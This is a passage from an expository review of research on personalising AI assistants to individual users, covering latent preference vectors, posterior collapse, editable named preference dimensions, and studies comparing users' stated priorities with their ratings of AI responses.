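Choices reveal only differences between scores, so scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned scores varied widely between values of z, which makes it harder to train one assistant for everybody. They solved this by replacing each score with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This probability is always between 0 and 1.

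The results on text look impressive, but the tests were limited. Poddar and colleagues simulated two kinds of user from GPT-4's grades in UltraFeedback. One always preferred the response graded higher for helpfulness, and the other the response graded higher for honesty. They removed every pair on which the two kinds of user agreed, so a pooled model could not do much better than chance. With a reward model based on Llama2-7B, their method correctly predicted 76.4% of choices, compared with 47.2% for a pooled model. With four kinds of user and the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. They set λ to zero in these UltraFeedback runs, which removed the penalty. They tested only the reward model for language models, and trained a complete personalised policy only for simulated robots.

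The method still beat earlier ones when a quarter of the user's answers were flipped at random. When all the simulated users had the same preference, it matched the pooled model (77.2% and 77.0%), so trying to personalise did no harm when users didn't differ. These tests don't show whether the gains hold for real users.

### Giving each user fewer numbers

The latent vectors in those language-model tests had 512 or 1,024 dimensions. Eight comparisons can determine that many numbers only because the encoder has learned how users tend to vary. Another approach is to estimate only a few numbers for each user.

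Personalised RLHF, which Xinyu Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, turns information about each user into an embedding and makes the reward model depend on it, as Poddar and colleagues describe. A system can build such a user embedding as a weighted mix of components that all users share:

user embedding = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

The components v₁ to vₖ are long lists of numbers that the system learns from everyone's data. Only the weights a₁ to aₖ are specific to each user. With five components, the system has to estimate only five numbers for a new user, however long the embedding is. PAL, another method from 2024, similarly places each user at a point between several learned prototypes and scores a response by its distance from that point.

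Reward factorization mixes scores instead of embeddings. LoRe and PReF, two methods from 2025, learn a set of scoring functions shared by all users, called basis rewards, and represent each user's reward as a weighted sum of them. Sliders use the same kind of weighted sum, but in these methods the functions are learned and have no names.

The number of basis rewards largely determines how many comparisons a user has to make. Each comparison constrains the weights in only one direction, so a system with k basis rewards needs at least about k comparisons, each testing a different combination of those rewards, and more because people are inconsistent. PReF chooses its questions as it goes, up to a fixed number. Xu and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated food choices with 24 comparisons per user. It correctly predicted 59.1% of new choices, while noise in the choices limited any method to about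 66%. Their own encoder, which builds on variational preference learning, reached 62.5%.

Pădurean and colleagues instead reduce the number of questions by assuming that the user never makes a mistake. Their system starts with a large set of possible weight vectors, and each choice eliminates those under which the rejected response would have scored higher. It stops when none of the remaining vectors favours another response by more than a small margin. This narrows the options quickly, but a single mistaken choice can eliminate the user's true weights. The system also looks for the best of 20 to 40 responses to a single prompt, so it has to start again with the next prompt.

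All the methods that share components have a weakness that sliders don't, because a user's weights can only combine patterns that the system has found in other people. Someone with an unusual taste that no component covers will get the nearest available mixture, and the estimated weights may not show that it fits badly.

### When two explanations fit the same choices

Suppose that each time the user picked one of the three short answers, the long answer had also refused part of the request and the short one had not. The user may like brevity or may dislike refusals. If a user with either preference would pick each short answer with probability 0.8, both explanations fit the choices equally well. If they were equally likely before the choices, they are equally likely afterwards. Three hundred more pairs of the same kind would not help, because every choice multiplies both probabilities by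 the same number.

Suppose the system infers that a user prefers short answers, when the user really dislikes refusals. This mistake does no harm as long as the shorter answers are also the ones that don't refuse, because either preference predicts the same choice. But if the user asks a borderline question, a one-line refusal scores well because it is short, and the user gets the kind of answer they dislike.

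The solution is to ask the user about a pair that separates the features, such as a long answer that helps and a short one that refuses. A user who dislikes refusals would pick the long answer with probability 0.8, while one who prefers concise answers would pick it with probability 0.2. If the user picks the long answer, the probability that refusals were the reason rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

A system can look for such pairs automatically. Poddar and colleagues select the questions whose answers should reveal the most about z, and in simulated robot tasks, half as many of these questions worked as well as random ones. But this method can only separate explanations that the latent vector already distinguishes. If the assistant's refusals are usually long, even thousands of users' choices won't show which of the two users dislike, and training may produce a single dimension for "short and without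 refusals". That dimension has no name, so the user cannot correct it as they could a named weight.

Researchers can also remove a known confounder by hand. When Xu and colleagues trained their model to write opinions for different users, they paired explanations that took opposite sides but had similar lengths, so that length could not account for the preference. This works only for features that somebody has thought to match, so designers again need a list, even though inference was supposed to free them from listing the qualities that matter.

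### When the latent vector stops mattering

A system can also appear to work normally while learning nothing about the user, a failure called posterior collapse. The encoder produces the same distribution for everyone, the reward model's scores stop depending on the preference vector z, and the system becomes a pooled model.

The training objective makes this possible. Suppose z has one dimension and the encoder gives a user a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The divergence from the prior is then 0.82. Suppose this z also raises the predicted probability of each of the user's choices from 0.5 to 0.8, which adds 0.47 per choice to the first term. With λ at 1, the gain from a single choice is smaller than the divergence, so training would favour an encoder that returns the prior for this user. With two choices, the gain would be 0.94, which is larger than the divergence.

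*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in systems that keep each user's data on their own device. Each device has few comparisons, so the penalty outweighs the improvement in predictions. Among other changes, the paper replaces the fixed prior with a mixture of the distributions learned on other devices, which gives each device some information about how people vary without sharing the raw choices.

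Too large a penalty cannot fully explain the collapse, though. Kim and Kim tried values of λ between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, which would make the penalty in the example negligible. On simulated data with four kinds of user, variational preference learning collapsed at every value. With two kinds of user, it collapsed at the smallest value but not at the middle one, so lowering λ does not reliably prevent collapse.

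They suggest two reasons why the reward model ignores z, the encoder's output. Preferences about text are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unstable early in training and the reward model learns to predict without it. The reward model also sees the whole prompt and response, which is often enough to predict the more popular choice. Once z adds almost nothing to the predictions, even a tiny penalty pulls it back to the prior. Koo and colleagues found something similar with a small model that already strongly favoured one response in each pair. To make the model use z, they hid its existing preference in half of the training steps.

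Kim and Kim detect collapse by constructing a user with opposite preferences. They take a user's comparisons, switch the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, and run the encoder again. In a run without collapse, the mean changed sign and the spread stayed the same, which makes sense because reversed choices imply reversed tastes but are just as informative. In a collapsed run, the encoder gave both users the same output. Both runs used a very simple dataset about pets, and the collapsed one used the larger of two Llama models.

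Their method, swap-guided preference learning, turns this test into part of the training. It adds a penalty that is smallest when the two means point in opposite directions and the two spreads match:

guidance penalty = ½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the mean and the logarithm of the variance for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are the same for the opposite user, and η, set to 0.1, gives the second part less weight. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so the first part is zero when μ and μ′ point in opposite directions.

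The method has two other components. The first reshapes the encoder's bell curve into a more complicated distribution. In this step, information that reverses under the switch controls only the position, and information that stays the same controls only the scale. The second component lets the influence of z on the scores vary between users. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B at the middle value of λ. A dimension counts as active if its value varies noticeably between users.

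| Method | Accuracy, two kinds of user | Active dimensions | Accuracy, four kinds of user | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four kinds of user, swap guidance prevented the collapse and scored almost five points higher than the pooled model. With two kinds, the older method had not collapsed, since 91% of its dimensions were active, but it predicted no better than the pooled model. A vector can therefore differ between users without improving predictions. The pooled model's score of 62.6% suggests that this version of the data kept pairs on which the simulated users agreed, so the scores are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues.

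The guidance penalty's contribution is less clear. With the penalty alone, the 8B model still collapsed and scored 57.2%. With only the other two components, it scored 62.1%, close to the full method's 62.2%. On the smaller model, though, removing the penalty lowered the score by about three points. The method's gain also shrinks when users supply less data. With only two to four comparisons from each user, the smaller model scored 58.1%, against 56.9% for a pooled model.

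### Whether the vector belongs to the user

The most direct way to check whether a vector personalises predictions is to replace it with someone else's. Xu and colleagues predict a person's unseen answers with that person's own vector, with the population's average vector, and with another person's vector. Comparing the first two shows how much knowing the person adds to knowing the population. The third is needed because any real person's vector might improve predictions, for instance by making the model answer more like a survey respondent. If another person's vector works equally well, the system has not personalised its predictions.

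On the simulated food choices, users' own vectors predicted 62.5% of choices, the average vector 49.7% and other users' vectors 51.1%. The test also used real answers from two surveys. In the World Values Survey, with respondents from the United States and Britain, people's own vectors were 8.7 points more accurate than other people's. In PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about their opinions and their beliefs about the world, people's own vectors predicted 63.2% of answers, the average vector 61.5% and other people's vectors 61.2%. The PrimeX vectors contained some information about the individual, but it improved accuracy by only about two points.

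An average gain can also hide losses. When Xu and colleagues used the PrimeX vectors to steer a language model, its overall accuracy rose because of large gains on questions where the person held a minority view. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on questions where the person held the majority view, because the model had often been right already and steering moved it away from the correct answer. Personalisation of this kind could therefore make the assistant worse for a user who mostly holds majority views.

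The system chose each question for what the answer would reveal about the person's other answers, and stopped when the remaining questions were expected to add little. On the larger survey, it asked an average of 8 of 131 questions and kept about 94% of the improvement available from a person's full set of answers. On PrimeX, it asked a quarter of the questions and kept 62.5%. These figures come from deliberate answers to statements such as "religion is important in my life", so they may not apply to a system that learns from choices between an assistant's responses. Xu and colleagues also warn that people's values predict their behaviour only modestly.

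The survey results also give some support to the claim that data can reveal dimensions nobody listed. The encoder's vector had 32 unnamed dimensions. When Xu and colleagues examined how the vectors changed the model's answers to the World Values Survey, the main direction of change was religious traditionalism, which combined religious belief, traditional morality and opposition to immigration. Nobody had specified that dimension, although the survey's designers had chosen to ask about all three subjects. The steered model's predictions for new respondents correlated at 0.73 with their actual positions on it. The researchers needed a separate analysis to discover what the direction meant.

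## The case for inferred weights that users can correct

Xu and colleagues had to work out, after computing their vectors, that one direction represented religious traditionalism. People who favour correctable weights want the system to name its dimensions before it estimates anyone's preferences. It can then describe its estimates to each user in words, and the user can confirm or change them.

The argument is that a system can track small differences across many choices, which a user can't, but the user often knows why they made a particular choice. In the earlier example, the system could not learn from three hundred more choices whether a user liked short answers or disliked refusals, but the user could make this clear by deleting one sentence. The system also proposes a list of qualities and a first guess at the weights, so the user doesn't have to start with an empty settings page.

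*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that estimated how each person liked an interface to ask for their input, then showed the six resulting numbers as sliders. All three participants preferred these sliders to a checklist of individual features. They said they wanted one profile for every task, which they could adjust when needed. Three people is a tiny sample. Wojtowicz and colleagues provide better evidence from experiments in which they built and tested a complete system of this kind.

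### Finding dimensions that have names

Their method starts with a collection of options from one domain, such as 100 films, and needs no data about any user. An encoder, a type of language model, turns the description of each option into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The method then has five steps:

1. The system draws 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair, which gives 1,000 reasons in all.
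3. The model groups the reasons into themes and condenses the themes into dimensions. Each dimension has a name and a description of its two ends. For films, the dimensions include emotional depth, action intensity and humour intensity.
4. The model judges which of two options ranks higher on each dimension. It makes every judgement twice, with the options in the opposite order the second time, and the system discards inconsistent verdicts. A Bradley-Terry model turns the remaining verdicts into a score for each option.
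5. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the 4,096-number space that best reproduces those scores.

The regression links each name to a direction, so the system can place a new film on the humour dimension from its embedding alone. The link is only approximate. If the humour direction also picks up family films, a user who edits "humour" will change more than the word suggests, as can happen with a slider.

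Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the biases of the language model that generated them. Their method also needs a domain and a collection of options in advance, and they did not study whether dimensions from one domain work in another.

### From choices and edits to weights

When a user chooses between two options, the system subtracts the embedding of the rejected option from that of the chosen one. It then measures how far the difference extends along each named direction. This step, called projection, reduces 4,096 numbers to ten if there are ten directions. In the ibuprofen example, choosing the short answer B over A gives −0.4 for thoroughness, 0.7 for brevity and −0.1 for caution.

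The system picks the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, relative to each dimension's usual range, and writes a sentence about each, such as "You aren't into action intensity". For films, it uses five phrases that run from "prefer to skip" to "love". Each sentence is based on a single choice, so many will be wrong, for example when someone picks an action film for its jokes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested two ways for users to correct these sentences. In one, the user keeps or deletes each sentence. In the other, the user can move it to any of the five levels, for example changing "love" to "aren't into". Each level has a numerical value, with the middle level at zero, and a deleted sentence counts as zero. For each dimension, the system averages these values over all the times it showed that dimension to the user. The averages form a vector, w̄, that represents the user's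 priorities according to their edits.

The system then rescales w̄ to the same overall size as an estimate made from the choices alone. The edits therefore say how the user's priorities compare with each other, and leave their overall strength to the choices. The final weights, w, are those that make this quantity as small as possible:

−log P(the user's choices | w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

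The part with the logarithm is the choice term, which is small when the weights fit the user's choices well. The part with λ is a size penalty, which pulls all the weights toward zero so that a handful of choices doesn't produce enormous weights. The part with μ is the edit penalty, which grows as the weights move away from w̄, the weights implied by the user's edits. It acts as a prior centred on w̄, and μ sets its strength, so the edits have no effect when μ is 0.

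In the formula, a user's edit can settle how to divide credit between two qualities when the user's choices cannot. In the example of short answers and refusals, if brevity and not refusing differ by the same amount in every pair, the choice term depends only on the sum of their weights. The size penalty then splits the credit evenly between them. If the user deletes the sentences about brevity and keeps those about refusals, the edit penalty shifts credit to not refusing.

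However, an edit partly repeats evidence the system already has. If a user picks a funny film, reads "You like humour intensity" and leaves it unchanged, the same choice affects both the choice term and w̄. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) warns about this problem in systems that show people the training data, or statistics based on it, before asking for their input. The system may count the same data twice and become too confident in a pattern that was partly chance. The risk is greatest for users who accept every suggestion without thinking.

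### Two experiments with people

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people read moral dilemmas and chose the more ethical or understandable action. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices. About a third of each group only made choices, another third also kept or deleted sentences, and the rest moved sentences between levels.

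To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted a model to all but one of a person's choices, predicted the remaining choice, and repeated this for each choice. They selected each model's settings, such as λ and μ, using other participants' data. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions, compared with ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
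| Keeping or deleting sentences, compared with named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Moving sentences between levels, compared with named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gains came from the named dimensions, in a comparison where participants never saw a sentence or edited anything. Random dimensions are a fairly weak baseline, so the researchers also tested the ten directions along which the options varied most. The named dimensions predicted choices better than those directions on the dilemmas and about equally well on films. Restricting the system to qualities that people can read about did not reduce its accuracy in these tests.

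The results for edits are less consistent. Keeping or deleting sentences gave the larger gain on dilemmas and no gain on films, while moving them between levels gave a modest gain on both. A designer could not tell from these results which kind of edit would work better in a new domain.

### Why edits help most when choices are few

The researchers also refitted the models on increasing numbers of choices. With only a few choices, the model that used edits scored well above the one that used named dimensions alone, but the gap closed as choices accumulated.

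This happens because every new choice adds to the formula's choice term, but the edit penalty doesn't grow with the number of edits, since w̄ is an average and μ is fixed. Suppose a user picks the shorter of two answers three times out of four, and the answers always differ by one unit of brevity. The choices alone imply a weight of 1.10 on brevity, while the user's edits put it at zero. With μ at 1 and no size penalty, the estimate after these four choices is 0.51, roughly halfway between the two. After 20 choices, with the shorter answer picked 15 times, the estimate rises to 0.88, even if the edits still put the weight at zero.

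This helps a new user whose edits are right, because the system can use them before it has much behaviour to learn from. It works less well for someone who keeps deleting the same sentence, because the system gradually stops responding to the deletions. A larger μ would give that person more control but might make predictions worse. On the dilemmas, the settings that predicted best nearly always had a μ of 1 or less, whereas the version that participants used had a μ of 2. Designers can also make edits binding. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender at Meta in which an edit overrides later inferences until the user changes it.

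### Preferred profiles that predicted no better

After the 20 choices, participants who had edited sentences compared two profiles of themselves, one that used their edits and one that didn't. They rated their preference on a six-point scale, with positive scores favouring the profile with edits. The average score was 0.47 or 0.64 on dilemmas, depending on the type of edit, and 1.07 or 1.37 on films. People preferred the edited profiles about twice as strongly on films, even though one type of edit had not improved prediction there.

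The result is even more awkward than the table suggests, because the table uses settings that the researchers selected afterwards for accuracy, while participants judged profiles built during the session with a fixed μ. With that fixed μ, edits on films raised accuracy by 0.1 points for one type and 0.5 for the other. Neither gain was significant, yet both groups of film participants preferred the edited profiles.

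Supporters of correctable weights can reply that a profile shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts behaviour. Someone who usually watches light comedies may want to watch more serious films, and a profile that records this wish could guide a recommender better even though it predicts tonight's choice less well. On this view, whether a person endorses their profile matters separately from its accuracy, which is also why some people treat endorsement as a test of autonomy.

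But people may also approve of a description because it is flattering or merely plausible. An older study gives some support for this. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) asked ten graduate students to collect news on two assigned topics. For one topic, each student could add and remove keywords in the profile that the system had inferred from their reading. The recommendations were less relevant with the editable profile, and 75% of the items students put in their reports were relevant, compared with 87% without it. One student removed 15 keywords, and only about 30% of that student's top 20 recommendations were relevant. Yet students rated their experience with the editable system slightly higher, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.4, though the difference was not significant. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the students could not tell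 good performance from bad.

That study measured relevance to an assigned topic, so it could not have detected a profile that matched what someone wanted to read. It does show that people can make a profile worse by editing it and still like the result. Ahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which editing improved poor profiles but typically harmed good ones. This fits the finding that edits help most when the system has recorded few choices.

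Flattery alone does not convincingly explain the film result. Both profiles sorted the same ten dimensions into a top five and a bottom five, so the edited one did not include more attractive names. Flattery should also have had more effect on the dilemmas, where one dimension was moral integrity, but the preference was weaker there. Wojtowicz and colleagues think that film preferences may be easier to put into words. A simpler possibility is that participants recognised what they had just told the system. A profile that repeats someone's answers from ten minutes earlier will probably seem right to them, whether or not those answers were accurate.

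Participants also rated the models' predictions, and gave higher ratings to the model that used their edits. The edits might have captured something the accuracy test missed. But each person rated only one prediction per model, and the researchers had selected the pairs of options because the models tended to disagree on them. A version of Xu and colleagues' swap test would be more informative. If people liked a profile built from a stranger's edits as much as one built from their own, their approval would be weak evidence that a profile was right.

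### Named dimensions for an assistant's answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their method to responses from language models, but did not test the result on people. The method produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure and depth. Together these covered only 6% of the variation among the responses, compared with 14 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The best possible set of 15 directions would have covered about 43%.

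The 94% of variation that the named dimensions miss is variation in the encoder's numbers for the responses, and some of it, such as subject matter, may have little to do with which answer a user prefers. The film dimensions covered only 15% of the variation and still improved predictions. However, low coverage leaves more room for inferred preferences that no sentence in the profile mentions, and users can't correct those because they can't see them.

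The dimensions for responses also overlapped more than those in the other domains. On a measure of independence where 1 means no overlap, they averaged 0.54, while the other three sets scored between 0.84 and 0.90. For instance, the list contains both "conciseness" and "efficiency". If a user corrected one, the other could still push the assistant toward short answers.

### Recovering named weights from comparisons

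If the attributes already have names and scores, a system can recover the weights by asking the user well-chosen questions. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives a method with a guaranteed limit on the number of questions. In this method, the user compares policies, which are general ways of behaving, such as always giving thorough answers.

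The system first finds the policy that does best on each attribute and asks the user to compare these policies to identify their favourite. Without the user's help, it then finds a set of other policies whose scores differ enough to reveal all the weights that matter. It must measure how much the user values each of these relative to their favourite. A comparison shows only which policy the user prefers, so the system makes the favourite worse by mixing it with doing nothing, until the user has no preference between the two.

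Suppose a user's weights are 0.6 on thoroughness and 0.4 on brevity. A policy that scores (1, 0) on these attributes is worth 0.6 to this user, and one that scores (0, 1) is worth 0.4. The system offers a choice between brief answers every time and thorough answers half the time with no answer otherwise. The second option is worth 0.3, so the user picks the brief answers. With thorough answers 75% of the time, the second option is worth 0.45 and the user picks it. At 62.5%, it is worth 0.375 and the user switches back. Each comparison halves the remaining range, which narrows toward two-thirds. The weight on brevity is therefore two-thirds of the weight on thoroughness, which gives 0.4 and 0.6.

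The number of comparisons grows in proportion to k log(k/ε), where k is the number of attributes and ε is the smallest difference in value the user can notice. With ε at 0.1, going from three attributes to ten multiplies the number by about 4.5. Precision is harder to get because the guaranteed limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one shrinks only with the cube root of ε. To halve that limit, users would have to notice differences one-eighth as large.

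This mathematical result assumes that users answer with perfect consistency, and some of the questions would be strange to ask a real person. Few people have a view on whether they would accept an assistant that stays silent a third of the time. Those who hate unreliability would reject such an assistant because it is unreliable, and the system would underestimate how much they care about thoroughness.

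The method of Shao and colleagues ends with a short list of weights on named attributes, which a user could read and edit. Being able to edit them would be a useful safeguard, because one careless answer early in the search sends it into the wrong half of the range, and later comparisons cannot correct the error. Pădurean and colleagues also assume consistent answers, but in most of their tests the system used 64 or 512 unnamed dimensions, so it produced nothing that a user could check.

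## Whether stated priorities match what people reward

Sliders and editable profiles work only if people can report their own priorities fairly accurately. Psychologists measured this ability long before AI assistants existed, mainly with a method called policy capturing. A person judges many cases that differ in known ways, and researchers use regression to estimate how much each quality affected the judgements. They then compare these estimates with the weights the person reports.

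Suppose a person rates 40 answers from 0 to 100, and each answer has a score between 0 and 1 for thoroughness, brevity and caution. The regression might give

rating = 20 + 30 × thoroughness + 24 × brevity + 6 × caution

Dividing the three coefficients by their total of 60 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the person had reported weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, their stated weight for caution, the third of these, would be four times the weight their ratings imply.

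In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed research based on regression and research based on Bayes' rule. Chen and colleagues note that how closely people's reported weights match their estimated ones depends partly on how researchers measure the match.

Chen and colleagues point out that a mismatch between reported and estimated weights doesn't always mean people lack insight. People may judge inconsistently, which makes the estimates unreliable. The researcher may also have measured the wrong thing, for example by counting warning phrases when the person thinks of a cautious answer as one that doesn't guess. A regression can miss a weight if the quality hardly varied, as with caution in the two ibuprofen answers.

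### Asking shoppers directly

Market researchers use either stated or inferred weights to predict which product someone will buy. In conjoint analysis, they show people whole products, such as laptops that differ in price, weight and battery life, and use people's choices or ratings to infer how much each feature matters. In the self-explicated approach, they ask people how important each feature is and how much they like each version of it, then multiply the two answers for each feature and add up the results.

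Some studies that compared direct statements with conjoint analysis found them equally predictive, even though conjoint analysis asks people to choose between products, which is closer to what shoppers do. One possible reason is that inferred weights are noisy when there are few choices. Suppose a shopper's true weight on battery life is 0.6 and the shopper reports 0.5. An estimate from ten choices might be right on average but have a standard error of 0.2, so it would typically miss by about twice as much as the report. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of choices, so the estimate would need about 40 choices to match the report.

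This is encouraging for sliders, but laptops are an easy case because the shopper and the researcher mean the same thing by battery life. A user and a developer may not agree on what "creative" or "safe" means.

### Seven priorities and 29,347 responses

In a working paper from October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared the stated priorities of 1,396 people in 35 countries with their ratings of AI responses. The data came from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 whose participants were later invited back for *PRISM-X*.

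Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities of AI responses were to them. Chen and colleagues used seven of these: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity and fit with the participant's own values. Each participant then held up to seven conversations, with a median of six. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

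Most participants said that nearly everything was important. The average importance ratings were 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality, 86.8 for fluency and 80.5 for safety. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each rating with the participant's own average, so that someone who gave factuality 95 and everything else 85 counted as prioritising factuality. They had to exclude 33 people who gave all seven qualities the same rating. Real sliders would have the same problem, because a user who moves every slider to the top hasn't shown which qualities they would trade for others.

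The researchers then measured 12 features of each response's text. Seven were rough measures of the qualities in the survey. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. For safety, they counted words and phrases about risk or caution, and for helpfulness, they measured how similar in meaning the response was to the prompt. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length and refusals.

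The analysis compared responses to the same prompt, rated by the same person, and adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. The table gives the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature | Change in rating (points) | In the survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Yes, as helpfulness |
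| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | No |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Yes, as fluency |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 | Yes, as safety |

Length had the largest association with ratings, although nobody had asked participants about it. Longer responses may have been better in ways the features didn't measure, so this doesn't prove that people like length for its own sake. The effect is also modest compared with the typical 52-point gap between a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation. The model and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

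### The same priorities under different measures

The main test was whether people who prioritised a quality gave more weight to it in their ratings. For each quality, Chen and colleagues allowed the weight to depend on the participant's stated priority:

weight = β + γ × stated priority

Here β is the weight for someone who considers the quality about as important as the others, and γ is the weight added for each standard deviation increase in stated priority. For helpfulness, β was 3.69 and γ was 0.69, so a participant whose stated priority was one standard deviation higher had a weight of 4.38 on relevance.

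Helpfulness was the exception, but that result did not survive a correction for testing seven qualities. A version based on the original importance ratings did survive it. Averaged over the seven qualities, γ was only 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08. When the researchers randomly shuffled priorities among participants, 17% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real assignment.

The text measures may partly explain this. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening response on the same seven qualities, and Chen and colleagues found that most of the measures did not match these ratings. Responses with more numbers and capitalised words hardly seemed more factual to participants, and responses with more caution phrases did not seem safer. Longer responses did seem more factual.

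The researchers therefore tried two other ways of measuring each quality. One combined all 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' perceptions. The other used the average score that other participants had given the model that wrote the response, instead of the response's text, so every response from a model rated as safe counted as safe. They calculated these averages from half the participants and tested them on the other half. They also removed the part of each perception that the rater's own priorities could predict, in case people who cared about safety tended to see more of it.

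| Measure of each quality | Average γ, tested separately | Average γ, tested together |
|---|---|---|
| A single text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| A combination of text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who said they cared about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. The match was specific to the quality, since the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of a different quality, such as safety with creativity.

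This result supports stated priorities, with two caveats. Averages over many raters contain less noise than measures of a single response, and noise pushes estimates like γ toward zero, so some of the advantage may come from averaging. Perceptions of the different qualities were also highly correlated (0.92 on average across the 21 models). After the researchers removed the general impression of quality that these perceptions shared, γ fell to 0.29 but was still reliably above zero.

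Poor text measures may not be the whole explanation either. People who prioritise factuality didn't reward length more (γ was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.36), though we might expect them to if longer responses seem more factual.

A "safety" slider can therefore work only as well as the system's safety scores. A reward model trained on people's judgements should produce scores closer to what users mean by safety than a count of warning phrases does. But Chen and colleagues did not test such a model, and their combination of text features predicted perceptions only weakly.

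### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants could also write comments about each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched these for requests about length, such as complaints that answers were too wordy or lacked detail. They found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% had asked for longer ones.

These requests did reflect the weight people gave to length. For each conversation, the researchers took the share of a participant's other conversations that contained a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. As this difference rose from 0 to 1, the weight on length fell by 6.16 points. Someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations would have a weight about 1.2 points lower than someone who made no such requests. The link also held, though less strongly, when the researchers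 used only requests from earlier conversations. Relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information about the weight on length.

The average weight on length was 5.56, so a participant who had asked for shorter answers once or twice would probably still have rated longer ones higher. A system that learned from this person's ratings would make its answers longer, against their explicit request. Supporters of inferred weights would say that the ratings show what the person really likes, but someone could find a long answer impressive when rating it and still not want to read long answers every day.

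The evidence about requests is weaker than it first appears. An independent check suggested that the search found only about a fifth of the comments that asked for a change in length, and that roughly a quarter of those it flagged were mistakes. In the 7,518 conversations set aside for the check, the search flagged only 22 explicit requests for brevity, compared with 295 for more length or detail, so the result is probably more about people who wanted longer answers than about people who wanted shorter ones. Requests also had no detectable link with the weight on length in the conversation they referred to, which is hard to explain if they express a simple preference.

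Participants also rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of a favourite response. The reasons they gave closely matched how they perceived the response but were only weakly related to its measured features. Someone who said they had chosen a response for its helpfulness usually rated it as helpful. The stated reason could be accurate, or they could have constructed it afterwards. Chen and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which people gave reasons for choices they had not made.

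### Whether either kind of weight predicts choices

The researchers then tested whether personal information helped predict which of two responses a participant would rate higher in a conversation the model had not seen. Their pooled model, which used the same weights for everyone, was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they added each kind of personal information or improved the pooled model.

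| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, with other people's perceptions | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Training on people with similar stated priorities | −0.11 | −0.33 to 0.12 |
| Weights inferred from the person's other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| The person's past taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
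| Written requests and comments | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Neither stated priorities nor inferred weights detectably improved predictions. Written comments were the only personal information whose interval lay entirely above zero, but their gain of 0.13 points amounts to about one more correct prediction in every 770. Even this gain could be due to chance, because the researchers tested 12 kinds of change without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and no change had a real effect, the chance of at least one interval above zero would be about one in four. The better pooled model gained more than eight times as much as the comments. It used decision trees, which can capture more complicated patterns than a weighted sum.

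Stated priorities were related to ratings, but the relationship was too small to improve predictions. A γ of 0.93 changes a rating by about a point, while ratings in the same conversation typically span 52 points, so the change rarely reverses the order of two responses.

Inferred weights failed for a different reason. People did differ consistently in how much they rewarded length. The average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across individuals. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses. A pooled model would serve these people badly, so there are individual differences for personalisation to learn.

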